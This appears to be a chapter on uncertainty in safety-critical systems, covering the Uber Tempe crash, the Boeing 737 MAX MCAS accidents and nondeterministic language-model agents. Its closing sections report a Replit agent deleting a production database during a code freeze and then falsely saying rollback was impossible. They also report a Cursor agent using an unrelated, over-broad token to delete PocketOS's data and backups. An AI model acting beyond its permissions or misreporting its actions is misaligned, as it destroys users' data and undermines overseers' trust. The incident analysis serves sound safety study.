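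Almost nobody outside the company was checking the safety of its tests. Arizona did not require a safety statement from developers that tested with a person in the car. The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), invited but did not require developers to submit reports on their own safety. The NTSB recommended making these reports compulsory for companies that test on public roads, and NHTSA (2020) restated the recommendation in its reply.

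The operator's attention fits under resources because the design relied on a person who might not be available when needed. The company's oversight is harder to place because it was not part of the car or its surroundings, but it helped determine how long errors in the car went uncorrected.

### Why a classifier's own scores can miss what it lacks

A learned classifier usually gives each classification a score, and a low score might be a warning of an object like this one. The NTSB's timeline lists classes without scores, so the numbers below are invented.

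Many neural networks finish with a step called softmax. The network first calculates a raw score z for each class, and softmax turns these into positive numbers that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) ÷ (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose the raw scores are 2 for vehicle, 1 for bicycle and 0 for pedestrian. Softmax turns them into 67%, 24% and 9%. Raw scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same percentages, because only the differences between them matter. The percentages therefore don't show whether an object matched all the classes well or none of them. They also add up to 100% across the listed classes, even if the object belongs to none of them. If the raw scores double to 4, 2 and 0, the percentage for vehicle rises to 87% without any new information about the object.

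Engineers can check the percentages against test data. About 87% of the objects that score 87% should be what the classifier reported. But this check applies only to conditions like those in the test. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, explain that machine learning theory assumes enough independent examples, drawn from the same mix of situations that the system will later meet. These assumptions often fail in practice, and the score may then be a poor guide to the chance that the classifier is right.

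A network trained on very few pictures of people pushing bicycles at night has little basis for classifying another. This uncertainty is epistemic, since more examples could reduce it. The network's classification score doesn't indicate how few pictures there were, so measuring the gap requires other information, such as a record of what the training data contained or a test on new pictures of the same kind.

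Another sign of trouble at Tempe was that the software reclassified the object several times in about four seconds, including from vehicle to bicycle, although real objects do not change type in this way. A separate monitor could have counted the changes and slowed the car until the classification settled. Burton and Herd suggest similar plausibility checks, such as whether an object has moved further between two images than an object of its type can. Uber's software treated each reclassified object as new, so it discarded the record that a monitor would have used.

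### Complexity in the task, the data and the learned component

Burton and Herd are mainly concerned with assurance arguments, documents in which a company claims that a system is safe enough and states its evidence and assumptions. They trace the weaknesses of these arguments to complexity in the task, the data and the learned component. This division differs from the Fraunhofer list.

Recognizing pedestrians is complex because nobody can fully define a pedestrian in terms of image pixels. Developers rely on examples instead, and what they specify always differs from what they intend. Burton and Herd call this difference the semantic gap.

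The data add uncertainty because they are only a sample of what the car will meet, and rare situations may be missing. Sensors are imperfect, and people label some images wrongly. The network itself adds more uncertainty. It may be too simple to capture patterns that matter, or so complex for the task and the available data that it picks up accidental details of the training examples. Large networks are also hard to interpret, so engineers have trouble predicting how they will respond to new situations.

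Burton and Herd express acceptable safety as a condition on probability:

P(guarantee holds | assumptions hold) ≥ acceptance criterion

The guarantee might be that the system locates dangerous objects to within 20 centimetres. The assumptions describe the conditions of use, and the acceptance criterion is the required success rate. The probability depends on how often each situation occurs on the road, which nobody knows exactly, so developers estimate it from test samples.

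Suppose a detector misses half of the people who push bicycles across the road at night, but only 0.1% of other people. If the first group makes up 1% of the people in the test images, the measured failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.6%. If it makes up 4% of the people on the actual route, the failure rate there is about 2.1%. A larger test with the same mix of images would make the 0.6% estimate more precise but no closer to 2.1%. If the test contained nobody with a bicycle, the measured rate would be 0.1%.

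Burton and Herd apply their analysis to a system for recognising pedestrians. One of their suggestions is to simplify the requirement so that the system must detect every obstacle, human or not. This simpler requirement would have suited the Tempe case, where the sensors detected an obstacle early and the problems began with classifying it. But the car would still have needed the obstacle's tracking history to predict its path.

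They are more doubtful about detectors that look for inputs unlike the training data. Developers must first define which inputs count as familiar, which brings back the problem of defining a pedestrian. Unfamiliar inputs are also rare, so the detector is hard to test. When the system fails, it can be difficult to establish whether an unfamiliar input was the cause.

They conclude that developers who understand either the task and its environment or the system's behaviour well may be able to make a convincing safety argument. If both are highly uncertain, they consider one inconceivable with the methods of 2023. They recommend starting under restricted conditions and relaxing the restrictions as evidence accumulates. Uber had done something like this when it resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

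### What has changed since

ISO 21448, the standard for cars that can be dangerous even when nothing has broken, fits the Tempe crash well. It covers triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness in the system's design, such as a person pushing a bicycle across a road away from a crossing. The standard distinguishes between gaps in the specification, such as the missing goal of crossing the road, and shortcomings in performance, such as the unstable classification. Developers have to search for unknown triggering conditions and deal with them before somebody gets hurt. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and Burton counts the operator's failure to monitor the car as an example.

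The International Organization for Standardization issued a preliminary version of ISO 21448 in 2019 and the full standard in 2022. A related document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, followed in December 2024. Developers now have a recognised vocabulary for failures like this one, and they largely lacked that vocabulary in 2018. It is less clear how much evidence should satisfy a regulator. Burton and Herd found no agreement in the industry on which methods are enough to evaluate a learned component.

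That question is still open in more recent work. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) compare autonomous systems that use AI with conventional safety-critical systems, and still find gaps in the assurance of the AI-based systems. They identify additions to conventional methods that could work together in a single framework, and they say these may partly close the gaps.

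A different approach is to calculate how much confidence an assurance argument deserves. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, describe every claim with three numbers that add up to one: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r pieces of evidence for a claim and s against it, the usual formulas are:

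belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

With no evidence, uncertainty is 1. With 49 successes and 49 failures, belief and disbelief are both 0.49 and uncertainty is 0.02. A single probability would normally be 50% in both cases, so it can't distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence that the system fails half the time. Softmax scores can't distinguish them either.

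Herd and colleagues also quantify each step of reasoning by estimating how far the conclusion would follow if the evidence held and if it did not. Uber's fleet had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. If each trip counts as a success, the uncertainty about the next trip is only 0.00004. But an operator could take over on those trips, so they are weak evidence of what the software would do without one. The method can represent that doubt in the step from the trips to the claim about the software, but somebody still has to estimate its size. Burton and Herd warned in 2023 that such calculations depend on starting values that themselves involve judgement.

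Companies have deployed driverless cars faster than methods for justifying their safety have developed. In 2019 the NTSB wrote that every production-level automated vehicle on public roads still relied on a driver to monitor it or take over. By December 2025, Waymo was running hundreds of cars in San Francisco without drivers. Removing the driver eliminates the risk of an inattentive operator, but also the chance that an attentive one will prevent a crash. Remote staff could have done little at Tempe, because the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

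## Functions with side effects: the automatic trim of the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed soon after take-off, one in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights a sensor gave a false reading, and an automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), responded by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. MCAS worked as designed, but Boeing's hazard tests had not covered how it would affect the aircraft or the pilots if the sensor was wrong.

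### What MCAS was for

A 737 pilot raises the nose by pulling back on the control column, which moves panels at the tail called elevators. The elevators are attached to the horizontal stabilizer, a small wing that can also pivot. Pilots adjust, or trim, the stabilizer so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the column. They normally trim with electric switches but can also turn a wheel by hand.

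The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. When it cleared the aircraft to fly again, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) explained that in some unusual nose-high manoeuvres the engines made the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow. MCAS corrected this by trimming the nose down, so that the pilot had to pull harder.

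A wing stalls, or loses lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. The FAA reports that the 737 MAX's basic stall behaviour met the rules with or without MCAS, and that only the feel of the column needed correcting. Euronews (2019) nevertheless called MCAS an anti-stall system. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, MCAS also served to make the MAX handle so much like the older model that pilots needed no simulator training to switch.

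The original version worked like this:

1. MCAS could act only with the autopilot off and the wing flaps retracted.
2. It acted when the angle of attack, the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, rose above a threshold that depended on speed. It then moved the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees a second. At low speed a full command was 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds. At high speed, where the stabilizer has more effect, the maximum was 0.65 degrees.
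3. Once the angle fell again, MCAS moved the stabilizer back.
4. The pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches. Five seconds after they released the switches, it reset, and if the angle was still too high it gave a new command.

The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Two flight control computers alternated between flights, and each read the sensor on its own side.

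### What a false reading did

With a correct reading, MCAS gave a push that ended with the manoeuvre. With a reading stuck too high, MCAS never moved the stabilizer back, and each correction by the pilots led to another command. The designers had assumed that pilots would use the switches to restore the trim completely. If the pilots restored it only partly, the next command started from a more nose-down position. The stabilizer's scale runs from 0, fully nose-down, to about 17. From a setting of 6, two full low-speed commands without correction would bring it down to 1.

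MCAS also had a side effect on the controls. On other 737s, pulling back on the column stops the stabilizer from trimming nose-down. MCAS had to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled this cut-off whenever MCAS was active. This removed a natural way of stopping MCAS and left pilots with two others, using the trim switches or cutting the power to the trim motor with a pair of switches between the seats.

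The cockpit alerts came from the same faulty sensor that fed MCAS, so they were not strictly a side effect of MCAS. A high reading set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and disrupted the airspeed and altitude displays. An engineer studying MCAS alone could leave these alerts out, but the pilots had to deal with them and the moving stabilizer at the same time.

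Boeing had intended every MAX to show an alert when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In 2017 it discovered that the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which about a fifth of airlines had chosen. Boeing judged that this did not affect safety and planned to correct it in 2020. Lion Air had not bought the display, so its aircraft lacked this useful alert. The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* adds that Boeing had rejected the idea of an indicator light for MCAS.

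### How the function changed during development

In late 2012, Boeing used a flight simulator to test what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. One test moved the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees, the largest MCAS command at the time. Another moved it for three seconds, the duration used in a certification rule on controlling an out-of-trim aircraft. Boeing classed both hazards as "major", which is worse than "minor" but well short of "catastrophic".

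In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall. This raised the largest command to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original limit. Boeing then repeated part of the assessment, and a simulator test of the full command at low speed gave a rating of "minor". Engineers concluded from analysis that the earlier high-speed results still held, because the limit at high speed had hardly changed. They also decided that the three-second case at low speed needed no new simulator test, because it was milder than a full command.

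This reasoning is sound for a single command. The stabilizer is less effective at low speed, so moving it four times as far is not four times as dangerous. The KNKT also reports that the simulator pilots could recover with the column alone, even after MCAS had run to its limit and beyond. But Boeing had produced the movement directly, without feeding in a false sensor reading, so the pilots did not have to deal with a stick shaker or conflicting instruments. The two hazards described in the report also each consist of a single movement, whereas on the accident flights the commands were repeated.

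Fraunhofer lists function alteration as a source of uncertainty, with software updates in mind. Boeing altered MCAS before the aircraft entered service, but engineers similarly had to decide how much of their evidence about the old version still applied to the new one. They checked mainly the features they knew had changed, which did not include MCAS's repeated activation.

### Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on the Lion Air aircraft. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high because of an earlier faulty repair. The installation test should have revealed the error. When the NTSB and Boeing later ran the same test on a sensor deliberately misaligned by 33 degrees, it failed. The engineer said his test had been satisfactory, but the photographs he supplied as evidence showed a different aircraft.

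That evening another crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta with the stick shaker running for about 96 minutes. The captain compared the displays, decided that his own were wrong and gave control to the first officer. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, warned that the aircraft was diving. After three automatic nose-down movements, the captain treated the problem as a runaway stabilizer and cut the power to the trim motor. When he restored the power a few minutes later, the movements returned, and he cut the power again for the rest of the flight. After landing he reported the conflicting instruments, but not the stick shaker or his use of the cut-out switches.

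The crew of flight 610 took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft the next morning. When they first retracted the flaps, the stabilizer ran nose-down for about ten seconds. Extending the flaps again kept MCAS off for nearly three minutes. The crew then retracted them again, with no discussion on the cockpit recording, and MCAS began to activate repeatedly.

From that point, the KNKT timeline lists 26 automatic nose-down commands in less than six and a half minutes. The captain countered the first 21 with his trim switches. In one exchange, MCAS ran for six seconds and moved the trim setting from 6.2 to 4.7, and the captain trimmed for eight seconds to restore it. Meanwhile, the first officer looked for the unreliable airspeed checklist, which he could not find at first, and then read it aloud. The captain did not tell him how much trimming it took to hold the aircraft level. When the captain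 handed over control at 23:30:48 UTC, the trim was at about 5, and the first officer brought it to 5.4.

| Time (UTC) | Automatic nose-down trim | Nose-up trim by the first officer afterwards | Setting at the end of the automatic command | Recorded pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 | Not given |
| 23:31:15 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds in two inputs | 2.9 | 65 lb (29 kg) |
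| 23:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb (37 kg) |
| 23:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 | 93 lb (42 kg) |
| 23:31:53 | Until the recording ended | None | Not given | Not given |

In the last minute, the stabilizer ran nose-down for about 24 seconds, and the first officer trimmed nose-up for 10 seconds. Under the certification rules, a design may require a pull of at most 75 pounds with both hands for a short time, and 10 pounds for a longer period. He was pulling harder than the rules allow and using too little of the trim that would have relieved the load.

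All 189 people on board died. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, counts nine contributing factors in the KNKT's findings. The accident depended on a badly repaired sensor, an incomplete report from the previous crew, a poor handover and the design of MCAS. But only the design allowed one wrong sensor reading to move the stabilizer, and every MAX in service had it.

### Ethiopian 302

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond to unwanted trim movements. The software stayed the same while Boeing worked on a correction. The FAA had concluded from the flight out of Denpasar that an average crew with no warning could identify and handle the problem. One flight was weak evidence for this, particularly since there was a third pilot in the cockpit. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors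 Issues*, regulators required airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but did not require formal training.

Shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa, its left angle-of-attack sensor read 74.5 degrees while the right one read 15.3. According to the preliminary findings that the KNKT summarises, the automatic trim commanded nose-down four times, but the stabilizer moved three times. The crew countered with the electric trim, then followed the checklist and cut the power to the trim motor. They were then unable to trim by hand. All 157 people on board died.

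Ethiopia's accident investigators wrote the final report, EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, it gives the repeated nose-down commands, set off by the false reading, as the probable cause. American and French investigators objected. The NTSB said that something, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane, and that the Ethiopians had left out its evidence for this. It also called their finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent airlines the information four months before the crash. In comments quoted by Aviation Week, the NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. The French investigators' summary line, in BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité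 par Ethiopian Airlines*, names the damaged sensor, inappropriate crew actions and MCAS together.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Even if a well-drilled crew might have saved the aircraft, as the NTSB believes, the design could still have demanded too much of ordinary crews. The FAA settled the design question in 2020 by requiring that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safety not depend on how quickly the pilots carry out an emergency procedure.

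### What Boeing had to change

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and lifted the order in November 2020, after Boeing rewrote MCAS. Three changes deal directly with the accidents.

MCAS now compares both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight. The differences were about 21 degrees on the Lion Air aircraft and 59 on the Ethiopian one. The comparison removes most of the uncertainty about whether the input is true. The aircraft could already detect a broken electrical circuit, but a bent vane or a badly calibrated sensor sent readings that looked normal. The comparison cannot identify which sensor is right, so the software switches MCAS off rather than choosing one. With MCAS off, the column may feel too light in rare manoeuvres. For smaller differences, the software uses the middle value of the two readings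 and its own previous result, which reduces the effect of a reading that swings up and down.

**MCAS gives only one command for each high-angle event.** The angle must rise from below the threshold to above it after the flaps are up, and releasing the trim switches no longer resets the function. On Lion Air 610, the left reading was already too high when the flaps retracted, so the new logic would probably have given no command. This change removes the uncertainty about how many commands will follow a single error, and safety no longer depends on the pilots fully restoring the trim each time.

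**The total movement has a limit.** The software compares the stabilizer's current position with its position when MCAS first acted. If the difference reaches a set value, MCAS shuts down while the pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the column alone. The FAA does not expect this limit to be reached, given the other two changes. However, the limit works even if repeated commands have a cause that nobody foresaw, so it reduces uncertainty about the size of the effect.

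The FAA required several other changes:

- The two flight control computers now check each other's trim commands. The review had found an extremely unlikely computer fault that could move the stabilizer and would have needed a timely response from the pilots.
- The message about disagreeing sensors works on every MAX, so pilots have a better chance of identifying the fault.
- The checklist for a runaway stabilizer now covers movement that is wrong for the flight conditions as well as continuous movement. MCAS stopped and started, so a pilot waiting for continuous movement might not have recognised it. The checklist also notes that flying more slowly makes it easier to trim by hand.
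- Repairers make a final independent check of each sensor's calibration, and airlines had to test both sensors before the aircraft returned to service.

The same order, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), also made airlines change the routing of the stabilizer's wiring.

In its response to the Lion Air report, Boeing promised that the software changes would prevent the flight control conditions of that accident from ever happening again. This claim is reasonable for the same chain of events, which three separate barriers now guard against, but weaker for new ones, because the repair was itself a function alteration. During Boeing's test flights of the revised software, a warning light came on unexpectedly because the two computers were using slightly different data, and Boeing had to revise the software again.

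MCAS can also still depend on a single sensor, because it keeps working if the electronics detect that the other sensor's circuit has failed. The FAA accepts this because a second failure on the same flight is extremely improbable and could produce only one command. The FAA also required Boeing to analyze and test how much force pilots need to turn the trim wheel by hand, and Boeing used the results to show that the system met the rules up to the maximum operating speed. The FAA left it to other bodies to review how well airlines maintain their aircraft and train their pilots. The official reports still contradict each other on whether the Ethiopian crew could have recovered.

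### An uncertain function or a wrong model of pilots

Burton's definition of function uncertainty includes unexpected effects and side effects, so it can apply to MCAS even though the same sensor reading always led to the same commands. Boeing knew what commands MCAS would send to the stabilizer, but its tests had not shown what would happen to the aircraft when those commands repeated, the column no longer stopped them and the stick shaker was running. Boeing had also enlarged the function and carried over part of the evidence from the smaller version. On this view, the crashes are a clear example of function uncertainty, and the remedy was to restrict the function, as the main repairs in 2020 did.

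The argument for classifying this uncertainty under the model starts with Boeing's own hazard assessments. In them, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement, act immediately to reduce the force on the column, and follow the memorised procedure if necessary. Boeing knew that pilots would have to respond, but it represented them as quicker and less distracted than they turned out to be. Under the rule used here, something known but wrongly represented belongs under the model. Even the crew that landed safely in Jakarta did not behave as assumed, since they went through three automatic movements before cutting the power. The captain of flight 610 countered 21 commands without ever cutting the power.

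The FAA's two responses provide a rough test of whether the case belongs under functions or under the model. In November 2018 the FAA told crews what to do, trying to make the assumptions about pilots hold, but did not change the function. Four months later the same function contributed to another crash. In 2020 the FAA required changes to the function so that much less depended on the pilots. This favours placing the case under functions, but one flight is weak evidence, and the NTSB would reply that the Ethiopian crew did not follow the instructions properly. The comparison also shows only which remedy was more dependable, since redesigning a function can make a wrong model harmless without correcting it.

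The accidents depended on both of Boeing's errors, testing only single commands and expecting pilots to respond immediately and completely. If Boeing had corrected only its assumption about pilots, it would probably have kept the same hazard rating, because a slow pilot could recover from one command with the column alone. If it had known about the whole series of commands and alerts but still expected immediate and complete responses, it might well have judged the series manageable.

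The uncertainty therefore appeared in the function but came partly from the designers' model of pilots. The case belongs mainly under functions because Boeing could limit what MCAS did, whereas no training programme could guarantee how every crew would react in a vibrating cockpit. But classifying it only there would leave out the assumptions about pilots, which the KNKT says Boeing used across all its aircraft models. A simulator flight with one sensor reading 20 degrees too high, all the resulting alerts and an unwarned crew could have exposed both problems before the aircraft entered service.

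## Functions that vary from run to run: language-model agents and their tools

A language-model agent may act differently each time it receives the same instructions, unlike the automatic trim of the 737 MAX, which sent the same commands whenever it received the same sensor readings. The language model chooses an operation, such as searching a folder or changing a database, and other software carries it out and returns the result. The model then chooses the next operation, and this repeats until the task ends. Developers cannot be sure which operation the agent will choose or what side effects it will have.

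### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax, the formula explained in the Tempe case, turns the scores into probabilities. The software then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model uses each drawn token to calculate the scores for later ones, so one different draw can change all the text that follows.

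A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The software divides the raw scores by the temperature before applying softmax, so lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely. At a temperature of 0, the software skips the draw and always takes the token with the highest score. The same prompt should then always give the same answer, but in practice it often does not.

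The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers do these calculations in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000 + 4 = 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,000 + 8 = 1,010

In the first line, each 4 is too small to change the rounded result. In the second, the two 4s add up to 8, so 1,008 rounds up to 1,010.

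The order in which a chip adds numbers changes between runs mainly because servers process requests from several users together, in batches. The size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its long sums, so a busy server and a quiet one may add the same numbers in different orders. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the tiny difference in the results can decide which ranks higher. A common explanation is that the many processors on a graphics chip finish their parts of the work in an unpredictable order. Horace He, in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), shows that this is not the cause here, since a chip that multiplies the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times gives identical results each time.

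The server is predictable to anyone who knows every request in the batch, but users see only their own requests, so the variation looks aleatoric to them.

Horace He tested the effect in September 2025 by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After he replaced the relevant calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

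The fix made the system slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions, neither of which He had fully optimised. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, soon added the method to their software, as they explain in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

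### How much agents vary

An agent makes many such choices in a row, and each affects what it sees next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents that tried to fix 500 real software problems. They tested twelve combinations of model, agent software and temperature, running each ten times on the full set of problems. The share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst runs of the same combination, and a temperature of 0 did not remove the variation.

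Results vary more on individual problems than in these totals. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on average. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of them at least once and 15.5% every time, so its success on 37.4% of the problems varied between attempts.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how agents' actions varied between runs. Six models each carried out 19 office tasks ten times with simulated tools such as email and a calendar. The order in which they used the tools was more consistent (0.87, where 1 means identical) than the arguments, the details they passed to each tool (0.69). Runs with more varied arguments did not fail significantly more often. This is reassuring for variation in search phrases and date formats, which made up much of the variation here, but a different argument in a deletion command could change what the agent deletes.

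Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be steadier.

### Repeatable is not the same as correct

Suppose an agent given a certain prompt deletes the wrong table in one run out of a hundred. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1%. With deterministic inference, the agent either always deletes the wrong table on that prompt or never does, and a single test shows which. If the test fails, the developer can reproduce the failure while looking for the cause.

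This is a real benefit, but the test result holds only for that exact prompt under the same conditions. An agent's prompt soon includes file contents, error messages and perhaps the date, so the prompt in live use will rarely match the tested one. If the fixed response is wrong, everyone who sends that prompt gets the wrong response.

Several measurements show that agents can fail the same tasks every time. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 100 database tasks three times each. It passed 65 on all three attempts, failed 28 on all three, and had mixed results on only seven. Removing random sampling can also make an agent worse. One model in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 31.4% of the problems at a temperature of 1 but only 20.4% at 0, although another did equally well at both temperatures it was tested at.

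Variation can also be a useful warning. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching several documents. The models averaged 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per question. They were right on 82% to 87% of the questions where they took at most two sequences, and on 41% to 65% of those where they took four or more. Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce both more variation and more errors.

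For three of the four models, Mehta could raise accuracy to 87% or 88% by accepting an answer only if three runs agreed, but this left about 40% or more of the questions unanswered. Checking for agreement could not detect errors on questions that a model consistently got wrong, and these made up 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors. The method also requires that running the agent three times does no harm, so it works for searching documents but not for making payments. An agent could still draft its plan three times before carrying out any of it.

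### Small failure rates over long tasks

If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance that n steps all succeed is pⁿ. An action that succeeds 99% of the time, done 50 times in a row, therefore succeeds throughout in

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

or about 60% of cases. To get through all 50 steps 99% of the time, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.98% per step, which means one failure in 5,000.

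The 60% is only a rough guide because real steps are seldom independent. An early misunderstanding, for example, can spoil many steps in a task. Assuming independence can also give very wrong estimates for repeated attempts. If the coding agent that averaged 34.4% had the same independent chance of success on every attempt, it would solve a problem all five times in only 0.5% of cases. It actually did so in 15.5%, because some problems are easy for it every time.

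The formula also assumes that any failure ruins the task. If the agent notices and repairs nine failures out of ten, the rate of unrepaired failures falls to 0.1% per step and the chance of completing all 50 steps rises to 95%. But the agent can repair a failed step only if the step's effects are still reversible.

### Read-only, reversible and irreversible operations

A read-only operation gets information without changing anything. Other operations have side effects, which may be reversible or irreversible. An operation is idempotent if repeating it with the same inputs changes nothing further, or in mathematical notation, f(f(x)) = f(x).

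| Operation | Can somebody undo it? | What happens if the agent repeats it? |
|---|---|---|
| Count the cancelled orders | There is nothing to undo | Nothing changes |
| Mark order 42 as shipped | Yes, if somebody knows its previous status | Nothing further changes |
| Raise all prices by 10% | Yes, if somebody knows how many times it ran | Prices end up 21% higher |
| Send an email | No | The recipient gets it twice |
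| Delete a database | Only from a backup | Nothing further changes |

The last row shows that an idempotent operation, such as deleting a database, can do harm the first time it runs, even though repeating it does no further harm.

Whether a deletion is reversible depends on the system around it. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small language models tasks with hidden hazards on nine kinds of database, using standard settings and no prepared backups. Protected data was permanently lost in 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite, but in none of the 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which by default saves a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table. The experiment exaggerates the gap, because more than half of all the losses involved only a spare copy of one table, and the researchers had cleared the log from which MySQL might have rebuilt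 its data.

### A payment with a lost reply

If an agent asks a payment service to charge a customer $80 and gets no reply, it can't tell from the silence alone whether the request never arrived or the service charged the customer and the reply got lost.

Suppose one payment request in 1,000 is lost on the way in, and one reply in 1,000 is lost on the way back. In 100,000 payments, the agent will get no reply about 200 times, and in about half of those cases the payment will have gone through. An agent that always retries will charge about 100 customers twice, while one that never retries will leave about 100 payments unmade. A better language model could not do much about this, because the agent doesn't know which of the unanswered payments went through.

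The usual solution is to make the operation idempotent. The agent's software attaches a unique key to the payment, and the service records the keys it has processed. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the original result without making a second charge, so the agent can retry safely whether or not the first request went through.

The key must be the same on each attempt, so ordinary software, not the language model, should derive it from something fixed, such as the order number. This also protects against a second payment if somebody restarts the whole task. Yagubyan mentions duplicate emails and conflicting calendar entries as similar dangers.

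### The Replit deletion, July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software. The agent deleted his production database, which held the application's live data, even though he had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. According to the AI Incident Database entry cited in *SNARE* (2026), the loss was 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 of companies.

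Lemkin had also instructed the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025). The agent then sent him a message that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. But in a later post, which LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the rollback did work.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data. He called this "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can only plan, according to Fortune (2025). NDTV reported that he also promised a refund and an investigation.

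Neither man's statements establish why the agent issued the deletion. Tom's Hardware quotes a reply in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", but a language model produces such an explanation the way it produces any other text, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback. In the experiment by Kaya and colleagues, the agent left no usable account in at least 20% of the trials in which it caused damage, mostly because it ran out of turns. In at least 4% of the reports it did write, it missed or denied the change. The database's own logs are a better place for an operator to start finding out what happened.

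### The PocketOS deletion, April 2026

A similar case the following spring is better documented because both the customer and the infrastructure provider published accounts. PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion happened on 24 April 2026 and took nine seconds. Rental companies lost reservations and could not find records for people who had come to collect their cars.

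The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. In a passage quoted by The Daily WTF, Crane wrote that nothing had warned his team that the token could also delete volumes.

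Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirmed that the token gave access to the whole account and conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens had not made the choice of scope obvious. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but the older programming interface that the agent called deleted the volume at once and made the backups appear to be gone. Railway later restored all the data, and it now delays deletions through that interface by 48 hours too.

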